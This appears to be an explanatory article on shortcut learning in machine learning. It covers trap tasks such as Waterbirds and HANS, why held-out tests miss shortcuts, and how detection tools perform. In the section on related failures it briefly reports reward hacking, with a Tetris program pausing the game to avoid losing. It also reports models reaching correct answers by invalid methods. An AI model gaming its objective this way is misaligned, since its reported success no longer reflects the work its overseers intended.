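# Shortcut learning in toy tasks built as traps: what they show about a learning method and why they can mislead

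## What a shortcut is and how a trap task is built

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model gets the right answers during training by relying on a pattern its designers did not intend, then gets wrong answers when that pattern no longer holds. Researchers can study this by causing it on purpose. They build a small task with an easy clue to the answer, train a model on it, then remove the clue and measure how much of its accuracy the model keeps. This is useful because the designer knows where the clue is, which is rarely true of real-world data.

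*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the smallest tasks of this kind. The researchers trained a plain neural network with three fully connected layers to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures made the same way, but its accuracy fell to random guessing on pictures where position no longer went with shape. It had learned to use the object's position and had learned little or nothing about its shape.

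A decision rule is the mapping from inputs to answers that a trained model follows. The intended rule is the one the designers want it to learn, which in this example is "answer by shape". A cue is any property of the input that helps to predict the answer in the training data. Shape and position are both cues here, and so is the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars. A shortcut is an unintended decision rule that scores well on data like the training data and fails when its cue stops predicting the answer. A dataset can contain many cues that a given model never uses. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in the image, could not have learned the position shortcut.

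A shortcut doesn't have to be simple, either. Stars and moons both appear on the left, and both appear at the top, so the network had to combine the two coordinates to tell them apart by position.

Shortcuts also differ from overfitting, the more familiar failure. An overfitted rule works on the training pictures but fails on new pictures of the same kind, so a held-out test, which uses new examples from the same distribution as the training data, detects it. A held-out test does not detect the position rule, because the stars in the held-out pictures are still at the top right and the bottom left. Detecting that rule requires a shifted test, which uses examples from a different distribution (often called "out-of-distribution" or "o.o.d." in the literature). The shift must also affect the feature that the shortcut uses. Randomizing the size of the objects would break a rule that counts white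 pixels but would not affect the position rule.

A shifted test can distinguish the intended rule from the shortcut only on conflict cases, where the two give different answers. For example, a star at the top left is a conflict case because its shape indicates a star but its position indicates a moon. If the designers place objects at random, about half of the test pictures are conflict cases. A pure position rule gets those wrong and the rest right, so its accuracy looks like random guessing. If the designers completely reverse the old pattern, every picture is a conflict case and the same rule scores zero. The model uses the same wrong rule in both tests, so accuracy on a shifted test means little without knowing the share of conflict cases.

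Worst-group accuracy avoids this problem. The tester groups the examples by class and cue value and reports accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Stars and moons give four groups: each shape in its usual positions and in its unusual ones. A model that follows only the position rule scores zero, whatever the mix of examples.

Why did the network not simply learn shape? Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the model parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

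$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the model's answer on input $x_i$ is from the correct label $y_i$. The shape rule and the position rule both label every training picture correctly, so nothing in this average favours shape. *Shortcuts*, an essay in The Gradient by the star-and-moon researchers, argues that both rules are valid solutions to the problem the network was given, and that the strong preference for shape is human.

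Animal psychologists met the same problem in the early 1900s. Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in Germany, appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him by varying whether he could see the person asking. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not, because he was reading the questioner's posture and face.

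### What makes a feature spurious

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a compact formal definition. Split the input into two parts, $z_{\text{core}}$ and $z_{\text{spurious}}$, and let $y$ be the answer. The second part is spurious if

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ at deployment,}$$

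where $\perp$ stands for statistical independence. In words: during training the spurious feature carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks, and at deployment it carries none. Shortcut learning is then a model's reliance on the spurious feature.

In their own example, the task is to predict, from measurements of a mathematical optimization problem, which of two search algorithms will do better on it. Both algorithms use only the ranking of candidate solutions, so stretching the scale of the scores while keeping their order changes many of the measurements but not how the algorithms behave. A model trained on all of the measurements reached an $R^2$ (the share of variation it explains) of 0.85 on ordinary test problems and 0.23 on stretched ones. A model restricted to measurements that stretching cannot alter scored 0.45 on both. So at least part of the gain from 0.45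 to 0.85 came from information that the algorithms do not use.

Stars and moons do not strictly satisfy the definition. Shape fully determines the label in that task, so once the shape is known, position adds no information, even in training. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats as canonical the case in which the core features predict the training label perfectly and the spurious ones predict it imperfectly. It uses a weaker condition, that the label and the value of the cue are statistically dependent in training and independent at test, with no conditioning on the core feature. Stars and moons meet that condition. Colored MNIST, a trap made of tinted handwritten digits, strictly meets neither condition, because its designers reverse the link between colour and label at test instead of removing it. The stricter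 definition can still fit stars and moons if we take into account that a network receives pixels and has to extract shape from them, which it does badly at first. Given only an imprecise estimate of the shape, position does carry extra information.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives a third definition, in which a shortcut is a rule that agrees with the intended rule on every training input and has a shorter description. For example, when the training set is tiny, a program that lists the positive examples can be shorter than the general rule, but it will reject every longer string that should be accepted. This definition reflects the tendency to learn simple solutions, but it excludes the shortcuts in most trap tasks, which get a few training examples wrong.

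Which feature counts as the core one depends on what the designers want. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of sorting photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. The lake behind a bird is spurious if the aim is to recognize the bird, but if the aim is to classify by habitat, the lake is relevant and the bird's features are spurious. The survey adds that the strength of a correlation doesn't matter, since even a correlation of exactly one can be spurious.

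Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, describe software that finds the features of a dataset that best separate the classes. In a set of COVID-19 chest X-rays, one of these features was the patient's position, because patients with the disease appeared closer to the scanner. A person had to identify this as a shortcut, since the statistics alone could not show that distance from the scanner is not a symptom. The researchers argue that this kind of human judgment is unavoidable.

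### Building a trap: Waterbirds

In natural data, somebody has to discover the cue and judge it. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. In a trap task, nobody has to discover the shortcut, because the designers plant it and build a test that exposes it. They choose the task, the cue, how strongly the cue correlates with the label in training, and how to break that correlation at test.

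The bird example in the survey is a real dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to test a mitigation method, which is a training method meant to stop a model from relying on shortcuts. They took an existing collection of photographs of 200 bird species and grouped the species into two classes. Seabirds and waterfowl (such as albatrosses, gulls, puffins and mallards) became waterbirds, and all other species became landbirds.

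The cue is the background. The bird collection includes masks marking each bird's pixels, so the researchers could cut out each bird and paste it onto a scene from a second collection. The water scenes were oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes were bamboo and broadleaf forests.

Then they set the correlation strength, meaning how often the planted cue agrees with the answer in the training data. They put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Other researchers have varied this number. *AIM* (2025) describes a second widely used version with a perfect match, so that the training set contains no conflict cases, and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) trains both with and without the mismatched birds. The difference matters because a 95% match leaves some evidence in the data that the background rule is wrong,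 while a perfect match leaves none, so something else has to lead the learner to use the bird.

Last, they broke the link between class and background in the test set by placing half of each class on land and half on water. The training counts below come from *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, and the test counts follow from the even split and the figures in *SwordBench* (2026).

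| Group | Training images | Test images | Does the background alone give the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | Yes |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | No |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | No |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | Yes |

A model that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images and half of the test images correctly, and its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

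Sagawa and colleagues took a standard image network, already trained on other photographs, and gave it ordinary training on Waterbirds. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average is so high because the researchers weighted the four groups by their share of the training set, to imitate a held-out test. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training images, so a model could misclassify every test image of a waterbird on land and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy.

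Sixty per cent is also well above zero, so the network was not relying on the background alone. It had fitted the training set perfectly, including all 240 mismatched birds, and some of what it learned about birds carried over. When training stopped after a single pass through the data, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what the background rule alone would give. How far a network falls into a trap therefore depends on details such as how long it is trained.

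Researchers use a validation set, separate from both training and test data, to choose settings such as the length of training. Sagawa and colleagues balanced theirs in the same way as the test set, which they acknowledge is unusual. In a typical application, the validation data would be a random slice of the training data, with the same skew, and they expected tuning for the worst group to be harder and noisier there. Anyone who tunes a method on the balanced set therefore sees many conflict cases before the test.

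Waterbirds copies a correlation that exists outside the laboratory, since real waterbirds spend more time near water. The survey calls such correlations world-induced. It calls a correlation sampling-induced if it arises from how the data were collected, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures. By that scheme a planted cue is deliberately sampling-induced, because the designers chose the 95% figure rather than measuring it in nature.

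Conflict cases can also help detect shortcuts that nobody planted. *UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers by collecting training examples that contain a surface cue but whose correct label contradicts it. If the model gives these examples the cue's usual label more often than it gives that label to examples without the cue, it is probably relying on the cue. The method requires enough such examples and can test only cues that a person or program has listed.

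### Adversarial perturbations, data leakage and reward hacking

Three other failures resemble shortcut learning closely enough to cause confusion.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, computed to make a particular model fail. For example, an attacker can alter the pixels of a correctly classified photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice and change the classifier's answer. A shortcut can make a classifier fail without an attacker, on an ordinary photograph of a gull in a forest. Geirhos and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning, because the invisible changes alter patterns that predict the label in the training data but that people never use.

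Data leakage means that the training data contain information the model will not have in use. Suppose a model has to predict people's yearly salary and one column of its table holds their monthly salary. It will score very well in testing but be useless for anyone whose salary is unknown. The remedy is to delete the column. A shortcut is different because the cue is still there at deployment (every photograph of a bird has a background) and only its relation to the answer has changed. The held-out score of a model with a shortcut is also accurate for data like the held-out set, whereas a leaked column makes the score wrong even for the population the data came from.

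Reward hacking concerns systems that learn by maximizing a numerical reward. The standard example is a program that learned to pause Tetris so that it would never lose. The objective is at fault because pausing satisfies the reward as written, and this happens during training, so no shifted test is needed to reveal it. In Waterbirds, every label is correct, but two rules fit the labels almost equally well. Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" broadly enough to include the Tetris case. A narrower sense that excludes faulty objectives is more useful for trap tasks. It also applies to agents, as in CoinRun, a video game in which the reward is correct but the position of a coin is a misleading cue.

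## Why a shortcut is hard to rule out

A high held-out score cannot show that a model has learned the intended rule. A shortcut can agree with the intended rule on every input that the training distribution produces, and the held-out examples come from that same distribution. Both rules would then get the same score, however large the test set.

A slightly more general version covers rules that agree on most inputs. If $f$ is the intended rule, $g$ is the shortcut and $X$ is a random input from the training distribution, then

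$$|\mathrm{acc}(f)-\mathrm{acc}(g)| \le P\big(f(X)\ne g(X)\big).$$

A classifier that uses the intended feature can beat one that uses the shortcut by at most the share of conflict cases, where the two features point to different answers. In the star-and-moon pictures that share was zero, so no held-out test of any size could distinguish a classifier that used shape from one that used position. In Waterbirds it is 5%, so a perfect bird classifier can beat a pure background classifier by at most 5 percentage points.

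The held-out score supports both hypotheses about equally. That doesn't show that a particular model has learned a shortcut, but anyone who believes it has learned the intended rule needs a further reason. The held-out data might contain enough cases where the two rules disagree to affect the score, or the training procedure might tend towards the intended rule. Without such a reason, testers can build cases where the rules disagree, or try to find out which rule the model uses by examining the model itself.

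Sometimes the shortcut gets a higher held-out score than the intended rule, which is worse than a tie. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show. If so, the most accurate rule on data like the training data has to use the ink, and it will score higher on a held-out test than a rule that uses only the skin.

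Held-out scores can also rank models in the wrong order. In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021) trained six image networks to classify faces by gender in photographs where hair colour was correlated with gender. All six scored between 98.7% and 99.8% on held-out photographs. When they changed the link between hair colour and gender, the scores fell to between 22% and 38%. The network with the best held-out score got 24%, while the one with the worst got 34%, the second-best result of the six. They report only one score per network, so part of this reordering may be luck.

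### Conflict cases in the held-out data

Correlations in natural data are rarely perfect, so a held-out set will usually contain some conflict cases. Whether they help depends on the numbers. Suppose the task has two classes, the held-out set has 2,000 examples, 1% of them are conflict cases, and 10% of all labels are wrong at random. The intended rule matches the label whenever the label is right, so it scores 90%. The shortcut gives the same answers on 99% of the examples. On the remaining 1% it gives the opposite answer, which matches the label only when the label is wrong:

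$$0.99 \times 0.90 + 0.01 \times 0.10 = 0.892.$$

The shortcut scores 89.2%, which is 0.8 points lower. For a share $c$ of conflict cases and a rate $\eta$ of wrong labels, the gap is $c(1-2\eta)$. The standard error of a score near 90% on 2,000 examples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{2000}} \approx 0.0067,$$

or about 0.7 points. So a tester who sees 89.2% can't tell whether it comes from a shortcut or from the intended rule and an unlucky sample. About 12,700 examples would make the gap three standard errors wide, but the tester would still have to know that the intended rule scores 90%. That requires knowing how many labels are wrong, which people usually don't.

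Comparing two models on the same examples gives a more precise result when they differ only in which rule they follow. If one follows the intended rule exactly and the other follows the shortcut exactly, they will disagree on about 20 of the 2,000 examples, and the intended rule will be correct on about 18 of those. The standard error of the difference is then only 0.22 points. But trained networks disagree for many other reasons. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of one language model on the same data and found that two copies disagreed, on average, on 6.9% of held-out examples. If random disagreements on 7% of examples are added to the 1% of conflict cases, the standard error rises to about 0.63 points, which removes nearly all the advantage of using the same examples.

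Chance differences of this size are common. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 runs that trained BERT-base, a small language model from Google, to recognize paraphrases. Test accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.80 points, the same as the gap in the example above. The estimated standard deviation on an unlimited test set was only 0.21 points, so most of the variation came from which examples were in the test set. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores beat the average test score by only 0.09 points.

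The arithmetic also assumes that labelling errors are random, but the cue that misleads the model may also mislead annotators. If they mislabel half of the conflict cases, the shortcut scores as well as the intended rule, and if they mislabel more than half, it scores higher.

The held-out set contains the examples needed to tell the two rules apart. On the twenty conflict cases alone, the intended rule would get about 18 right and the shortcut about 2. Averaging those cases with the 1,980 other examples hides the difference, and picking them out requires knowing what the cue is.

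### Whether training settles the choice

Training procedures have tendencies of their own, such as a bias towards simple rules, but these are often too inconsistent to reassure us that a model has learned the intended rule. They might still lead it to that rule when the data don't rule out a shortcut.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same held-out performance. They test for this by repeating the training with a different random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary details such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. They then run the resulting models on "stress tests", each built to check one behaviour. Every run should have the same defect if the data force a shortcut on the model, as in the ink example, whereas the runs will differ if the pipeline is underspecified. They found such differences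 in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

In the best-known case, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT model (trained it further) 100 separate times on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The model had to decide whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, a task called natural language inference. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small final classifier.

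They then tested all 100 models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs written to expose three shortcuts that work well on MNLI.

| Shortcut: answer "implies" if the second sentence... | First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| is an unbroken stretch of the first | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
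| is a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

For each shortcut, HANS also contains pairs on which the shortcut gives the right answer. A model that follows it will get all of those pairs right and all of the conflict cases wrong.

On held-out MNLI examples, the 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", they scored between 0% and 66.2%. Across all the cases where word overlap suggests the wrong answer, the range was 5% to 55%. The higher-scoring models seem to have found a different kind of solution, not just a better version of the same one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work in which the models that did better on the swapped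 pairs and those that did worse were in separate low-error regions of the training landscape. Even so, HANS has only two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%, and the best of the 100 models did only modestly better than that on the swapped pairs.

These results are from 2019 and 2020, and BERT is tiny by current standards, but the random seed still matters in newer systems. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter speech recognition model with six seeds. On held-out recordings, the six runs' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a more varied collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run that did best on the held-out recordings did worst. All six runs began from identical weights, so the seed could affect little beyond the order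 of the data and which units were randomly switched off during training. An eight-billion-parameter version of the model, trained with three seeds, had a smaller spread on Common Voice, 2.66 points.

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small networks, identical except for the seed, on text about geometric relations between 5,175 cities, then fine-tuned each one to give the angle between two lines connecting cities. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The median network got 89% of held-out questions of this kind right. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 networks reached 30%. Choosing networks by pretraining loss would hardly have helped, since only 2 of those 15 were among the 27 with the lowest loss. The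 task had no planted cue, so the weak networks may not be following any shortcut that a person could name. But the results do show that two networks' agreement on familiar inputs is weak evidence that they will agree on unfamiliar ones. When Yang and Park trained a weak network to imitate a strong one's outputs on the pretraining text, the two agreed more often, yet the weak one still scored 7% on mixed questions after fine-tuning. Copying the strong network's internal representation of the cities raised two weak networks to 28% and 27%.

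Yang and Park also found a way to make the held-out score more informative. They repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for changing the network's internal representation of the cities. Held-out accuracy then ranged from 10% to 86%, and its correlation with accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.51 to 0.67. Without the penalty, a network with a poor representation could reshape that representation to fit the new task. The result is consistent with the two premises, since a held-out test still can't separate two rules that agree on its examples. The penalty makes training less likely to find a rule that works only on familiar questions.

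Newer language models' results on HANS depend on how they are used. Models fine-tuned on MNLI still rely on the shortcuts. In the *UNMASK* experiments, ordinary fine-tuned BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the word-overlap conflict cases. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that, after fine-tuning on a small part of MNLI, a LLaMA model scored 39.2% and a Qwen model 45.1% on the HANS pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. The paper's own training method raised these scores to 47.5% and 50.3%, which is still about chance. Making models larger may not be enough to fix this. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites an earlier comparison in which GPT-3, fine-tuned on MNLI, did about as well on HANS as the much smaller RoBERTa.

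A model that answers from a prompt, without fine-tuning, has had less chance to learn MNLI's particular shortcuts. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a 530-billion-parameter model scored 51.6% on HANS without examples in the prompt and 73.2% with several. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on HANS and four other inference datasets. The models mostly did poorly without examples and much better with even one, and larger models did better than smaller ones on most of the datasets. Small models can still do poorly, and *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B. An overall score like that could come from guessing or from following a shortcut, because both give about 50%.

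A related problem occurs when frontier models answer much harder questions. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined the written solutions behind correct answers to science problems. Depending on the model, they judged that between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers marked correct came from invalid methods, such as guessing or trying numbers until one fit. The share rose with difficulty, from 2.2% on common problems to 37.4% on HLE, a benchmark of very hard questions. "Shortcut" has a looser meaning here, since trying numbers doesn't depend on a cue in the training data. But the scoring has the same weakness, because a grader who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the method was valid.

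### Crossing the cue with the label

If the held-out data contain too few conflict cases, testers can make some by crossing the cue with the label, as in the Waterbirds test set. HANS does the same for three shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues describe "contrastive" tests, in which the tester changes one thing about an example, such as the scene behind a bird, and checks whether the model's answer changes when it shouldn't.

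This works very well when someone has correctly named the cue. But the number of groups grows quickly with the number of cues. If the label and each of $k$ cues can take two values, there are $2^{k+1}$ groups. One cue gives the four groups of Waterbirds, ten give 2,048, and twenty give about 2.1 million. At 50 examples per group, a test for ten cues needs 102,400 examples and a test for twenty needs about 105 million.

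Testers who can manipulate the inputs can set every named cue at random in each example. This breaks all the correlations at once and takes fewer examples than filling every group. If a model relies heavily on some of the cues, the average score will show it, but the test won't give a reliable worst-group accuracy because most groups will have few examples or none.

Testing the cues one at a time takes even less work, but it can miss a shortcut completely. The position rule for stars and moons, for example, needed both coordinates. A tester who suspected only the left-right position could sort the held-out pictures into stars on the left, stars on the right, moons on the left and moons on the right. The position rule would score 100% in all four groups, and it would do the same if the tester sorted by top and bottom instead.

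Some tests can detect a shortcut without researchers having to guess the cue in advance. *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (Benjamin Heinzerling, The Gradient, 2019) discusses a test of BERT by the researchers Niven and Kao. The model read a claim and a reason for it, then chose which of two further statements would make the argument valid. It got 77% right. When Niven and Kao gave it only the two statements, it still got 71% right, though those statements alone aren't enough to reason about the argument. Words such as "not" gave away the answer. To design this test, the researchers only had to decide which part of the input should be insufficient.

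A high score on partial input shows that the dataset contains usable cues, but it doesn't prove that a model given the full input uses them. Niven and Kao therefore built a version of the dataset in which the cue words no longer predicted the answer, and BERT's accuracy dropped to chance.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) applies a partial-input test to current models. The researchers removed all the nouns from MNLI sentence pairs and measured how much of each model's above-chance accuracy survived. GPT-4o kept 56% of it, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. An older RoBERTa model, fine-tuned for the task, kept 72%. The newer models therefore rely less on what remains without the nouns, but they still do far better than chance. Shortcuts can't be credited with all of that accuracy, because some pairs are still answerable without nouns. For example, the MNLI pair "You outwitted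 me" and "You have never outwitted me" contains no nouns and is an obvious contradiction. We can't tell from the percentages how many such pairs there are.

All of these tests rely on a person's suspicion about the cue or the input. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that, without further information or assumptions, no algorithm can replace that person by finding the unreliable cues in the data. Their proof concerns "invariant" features, which directly cause the label and so keep the same relation to it across data sources, whereas a spurious feature's relation to the label can change.

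Their example has two features, which we can call shape and colour, and takes equal amounts of data from two sources. The percentages show how often each feature agrees with the label.

| Which feature is invariant | Feature | Source 1 | Source 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| | Colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Colour | Shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| | Colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

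The pooled column is the same in both worlds. Every more detailed statistic of the pooled data is also the same, because shape and colour vary independently once the label is known. For instance, shape and colour both agree with the label at once in 63.75% of examples, whichever feature is invariant. An algorithm that receives only the pooled examples must therefore treat the two worlds identically, and it will be wrong in one of them. If the sources are kept apart, the invariant feature is easy to identify because it is equally reliable in both sources and the other feature is not.

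Conflict cases don't help here, although shape and colour predict different labels in 32.5% of the pooled examples. In most of those examples, the label matches the one colour predicts, whether colour is the invariant feature or the spurious one. Conflict cases were useful in the earlier arithmetic only because the intended rule was assumed to be the more accurate one.

Lin and colleagues proved that any data of this kind could also have come from a process with different invariant features. They demonstrated the problem with two sets of coloured digits. In the first, shape was invariant and colour was spurious, and in the second the roles were reversed. A method that tries to infer the sources from the pooled data scored 67.2% on the first set's shifted test and 17.8% on the second's. A method that was given the sources scored 66.4% and 84.7%.

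The theorem rules out identifying the invariant features from the inputs and labels alone, however many there are. It still allows methods that add an assumption, for example that ordinary training will pick up the spurious feature first, or additional data, such as when and where each example was recorded. Lin and colleagues give conditions under which additional data are enough to identify these features.

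### Inspecting the model

A tester who doesn't know what the cue is might look for it by examining how the model reaches its answers. For text, the usual tools are salience methods, which score each word by how much it contributed to the answer. If an actor's name gets the highest score when a model classifies a film review, the model is probably relying on a shortcut.

A shortcut is hard to rule out because the methods for identifying which words a model relied on can give conflicting results. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Filippova and Ebert (2022) show a film review in which the word "eastwood" gets the highest score from one method, the lowest from another and a middling one from two more. On natural data nobody knows which words the model used, so nobody can tell which method is right. They and their colleagues at Google therefore planted a shortcut and checked which methods could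 find it.

Researchers took a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative and invented two words, "zeroa" and "onea". They inserted both words at random places in some of the reviews and set the label by which of the two came first. In other reviews they inserted only one of the words and left the label alone, so that neither word was informative without the other. They then trained BERT on the mixture and confirmed that it had learned the shortcut. It scored 100% on a test set in which every review contained both words, while a BERT trained on the original reviews scored no better than chance. Because the researchers now knew which words mattered, they could measure how often each method for identifying important words ranked the two planted words at the top.

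The simplest method, which measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each word's numerical representation, had a precision of 1.00. LIME, which hides words and measures how the answer changes, had 0.78, and Integrated Gradients had 0.71. The fourth method, which differs from the simplest mainly in how it turns the same sensitivities into a score, had 0.31. This ranking isn't universal, since a method that worked well on one model could fail on another. Single planted words were easy to find, but pairs were harder.

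In this test the graders knew which words to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the inspector doesn't know the cue. They trained image networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three cues in one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if it then put more than 85% of those images in the cue's class, and as normal if it put fewer than 10% there.

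The researchers then compared explanations of both kinds of network. Heat maps, which highlight the influential parts of an image, marked the tag when the image contained it and the network relied on it. But they often marked the tag for normal networks too, which is a false alarm. An inspector who doesn't suspect the tag may also never look at an image that has one, so the researchers compared heat maps for images without the cue. They concluded that these maps wouldn't alert anybody, but their numbers are less clear. On the hand X-rays, three of the four heat-map methods produced maps for the two networks with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' own scale, so the maps did differ. An inspector in a hospital, though, has only one network and would have to notice something odd in its map without a normal version to compare it with. None of the heat-map methods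 reliably revealed the blur.

Another method, TCAV, measures how much a network's answers depend on a concept the user supplies, such as "stripes". It raised fewer false alarms and could detect the tag and the stripes, but only if the user thought to test for them.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate on a five-point scale whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. People who had not been warned about possible cues gave classifiers that relied on one a median rating of 3 when shown any of the three kinds of explanation, and 4 when shown none. So the explanations made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. Even among people who had been warned, only those using TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

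*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It proposes a different way of scoring explanations and argues that some methods may be able to detect cues the user doesn't know about. Evaluations on both sides of the dispute often use planted cues too, because grading a detector requires knowing the right answer.

Inspecting a network's internals can help predict its behavior without producing an explanation that people can read. Yang and Park fitted a simple linear model to each pretrained network's internal activations to predict which networks would do well on mixed-region questions. The top tenth of their ranking contained 7 of the 15 best networks, while a random tenth would contain one or two. The ranking did better than pretraining loss, but its top tenth still missed more than half of the 15 best. Yang and Park could check the method only because they had a shifted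 test to compare it with.

So the tools for finding unknown shortcuts are tested on known ones, and a tool that does well on planted words or hospital tags may not do well on other kinds of cue. Filippova and Ebert expect their own ranking to be a guide for shortcuts that consist of particular words, but they advise repeating the whole procedure for shortcuts based on grammar or on overlap between sentences, which are the kinds that HANS tests for.

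## What makes a learner take the planted shortcut

The designers of a trap task choose how strongly the cue correlates with the label, how easy the cue is to extract from the input, how hard the intended rule is, which model to train, and how long to train it. The strength of the correlation determines how many training examples remain in which the cue and the intended rule conflict. Each of these choices can change which rule the model learns, and the effect of one often depends on the others.

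### Predictivity and availability

A model often relies on one cue even when another predicts the answer better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a given model can extract it from the input.

Their artificial data begin with two numbers per example, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Both tend to be positive in one class and negative in the other. The predictivity of feature $i$, with value $z_i$, is how often its sign matches the label $y$:

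$$\rho_i = P\big(y = \mathrm{sign}(z_i)\big).$$

The core feature had a predictivity of 0.9, and the shortcut had 0.9 or less. The model received only a list of 100 values that mixed the two features. Multiplying the shortcut's contribution to that list by a positive constant made it more available without changing its predictivity, because the shortcut's sign stayed the same.

Since neither feature is perfect, even the best classifier may use both. The researchers therefore measured bias as how much more a trained network relied on the shortcut than the statistically optimal classifier did. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied too much on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was the less predictive of the two. Deeper networks were more biased on the same data, and networks with linear units were much less biased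 than nonlinear ones.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a condition for a very wide network with one nonlinear hidden layer. Let $a$ be a feature's amplification and $\mu$ the distance of its class averages from zero, in standard deviations. The network is more sensitive to the shortcut than to the core feature when

$$a_{\text{shortcut}}\,\mu_{\text{shortcut}} > a_{\text{core}}\,\mu_{\text{core}}.$$

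Predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9 correspond to $\mu$ values of 1.04 and 1.28, so amplifying the weaker feature by 1.24 would be enough to make the learner favor it. The derivation relies on several approximations, though, and the two sensitivities first differ in their ninth derivatives. It predicts the direction of the bias but gives little idea of its size.

Size is one source of availability in images. In one experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape carried one feature. ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, relied too heavily on the larger shape even when it was less predictive. This may partly explain why backgrounds are such effective shortcuts. On versions of Waterbirds, enlarging the birds, removing patches of the background or removing its colour all raised accuracy on conflict cases. A designer who pastes in larger birds therefore builds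 a weaker trap, even if the number of images in each group stays the same.

### Simple cues and complicated rules

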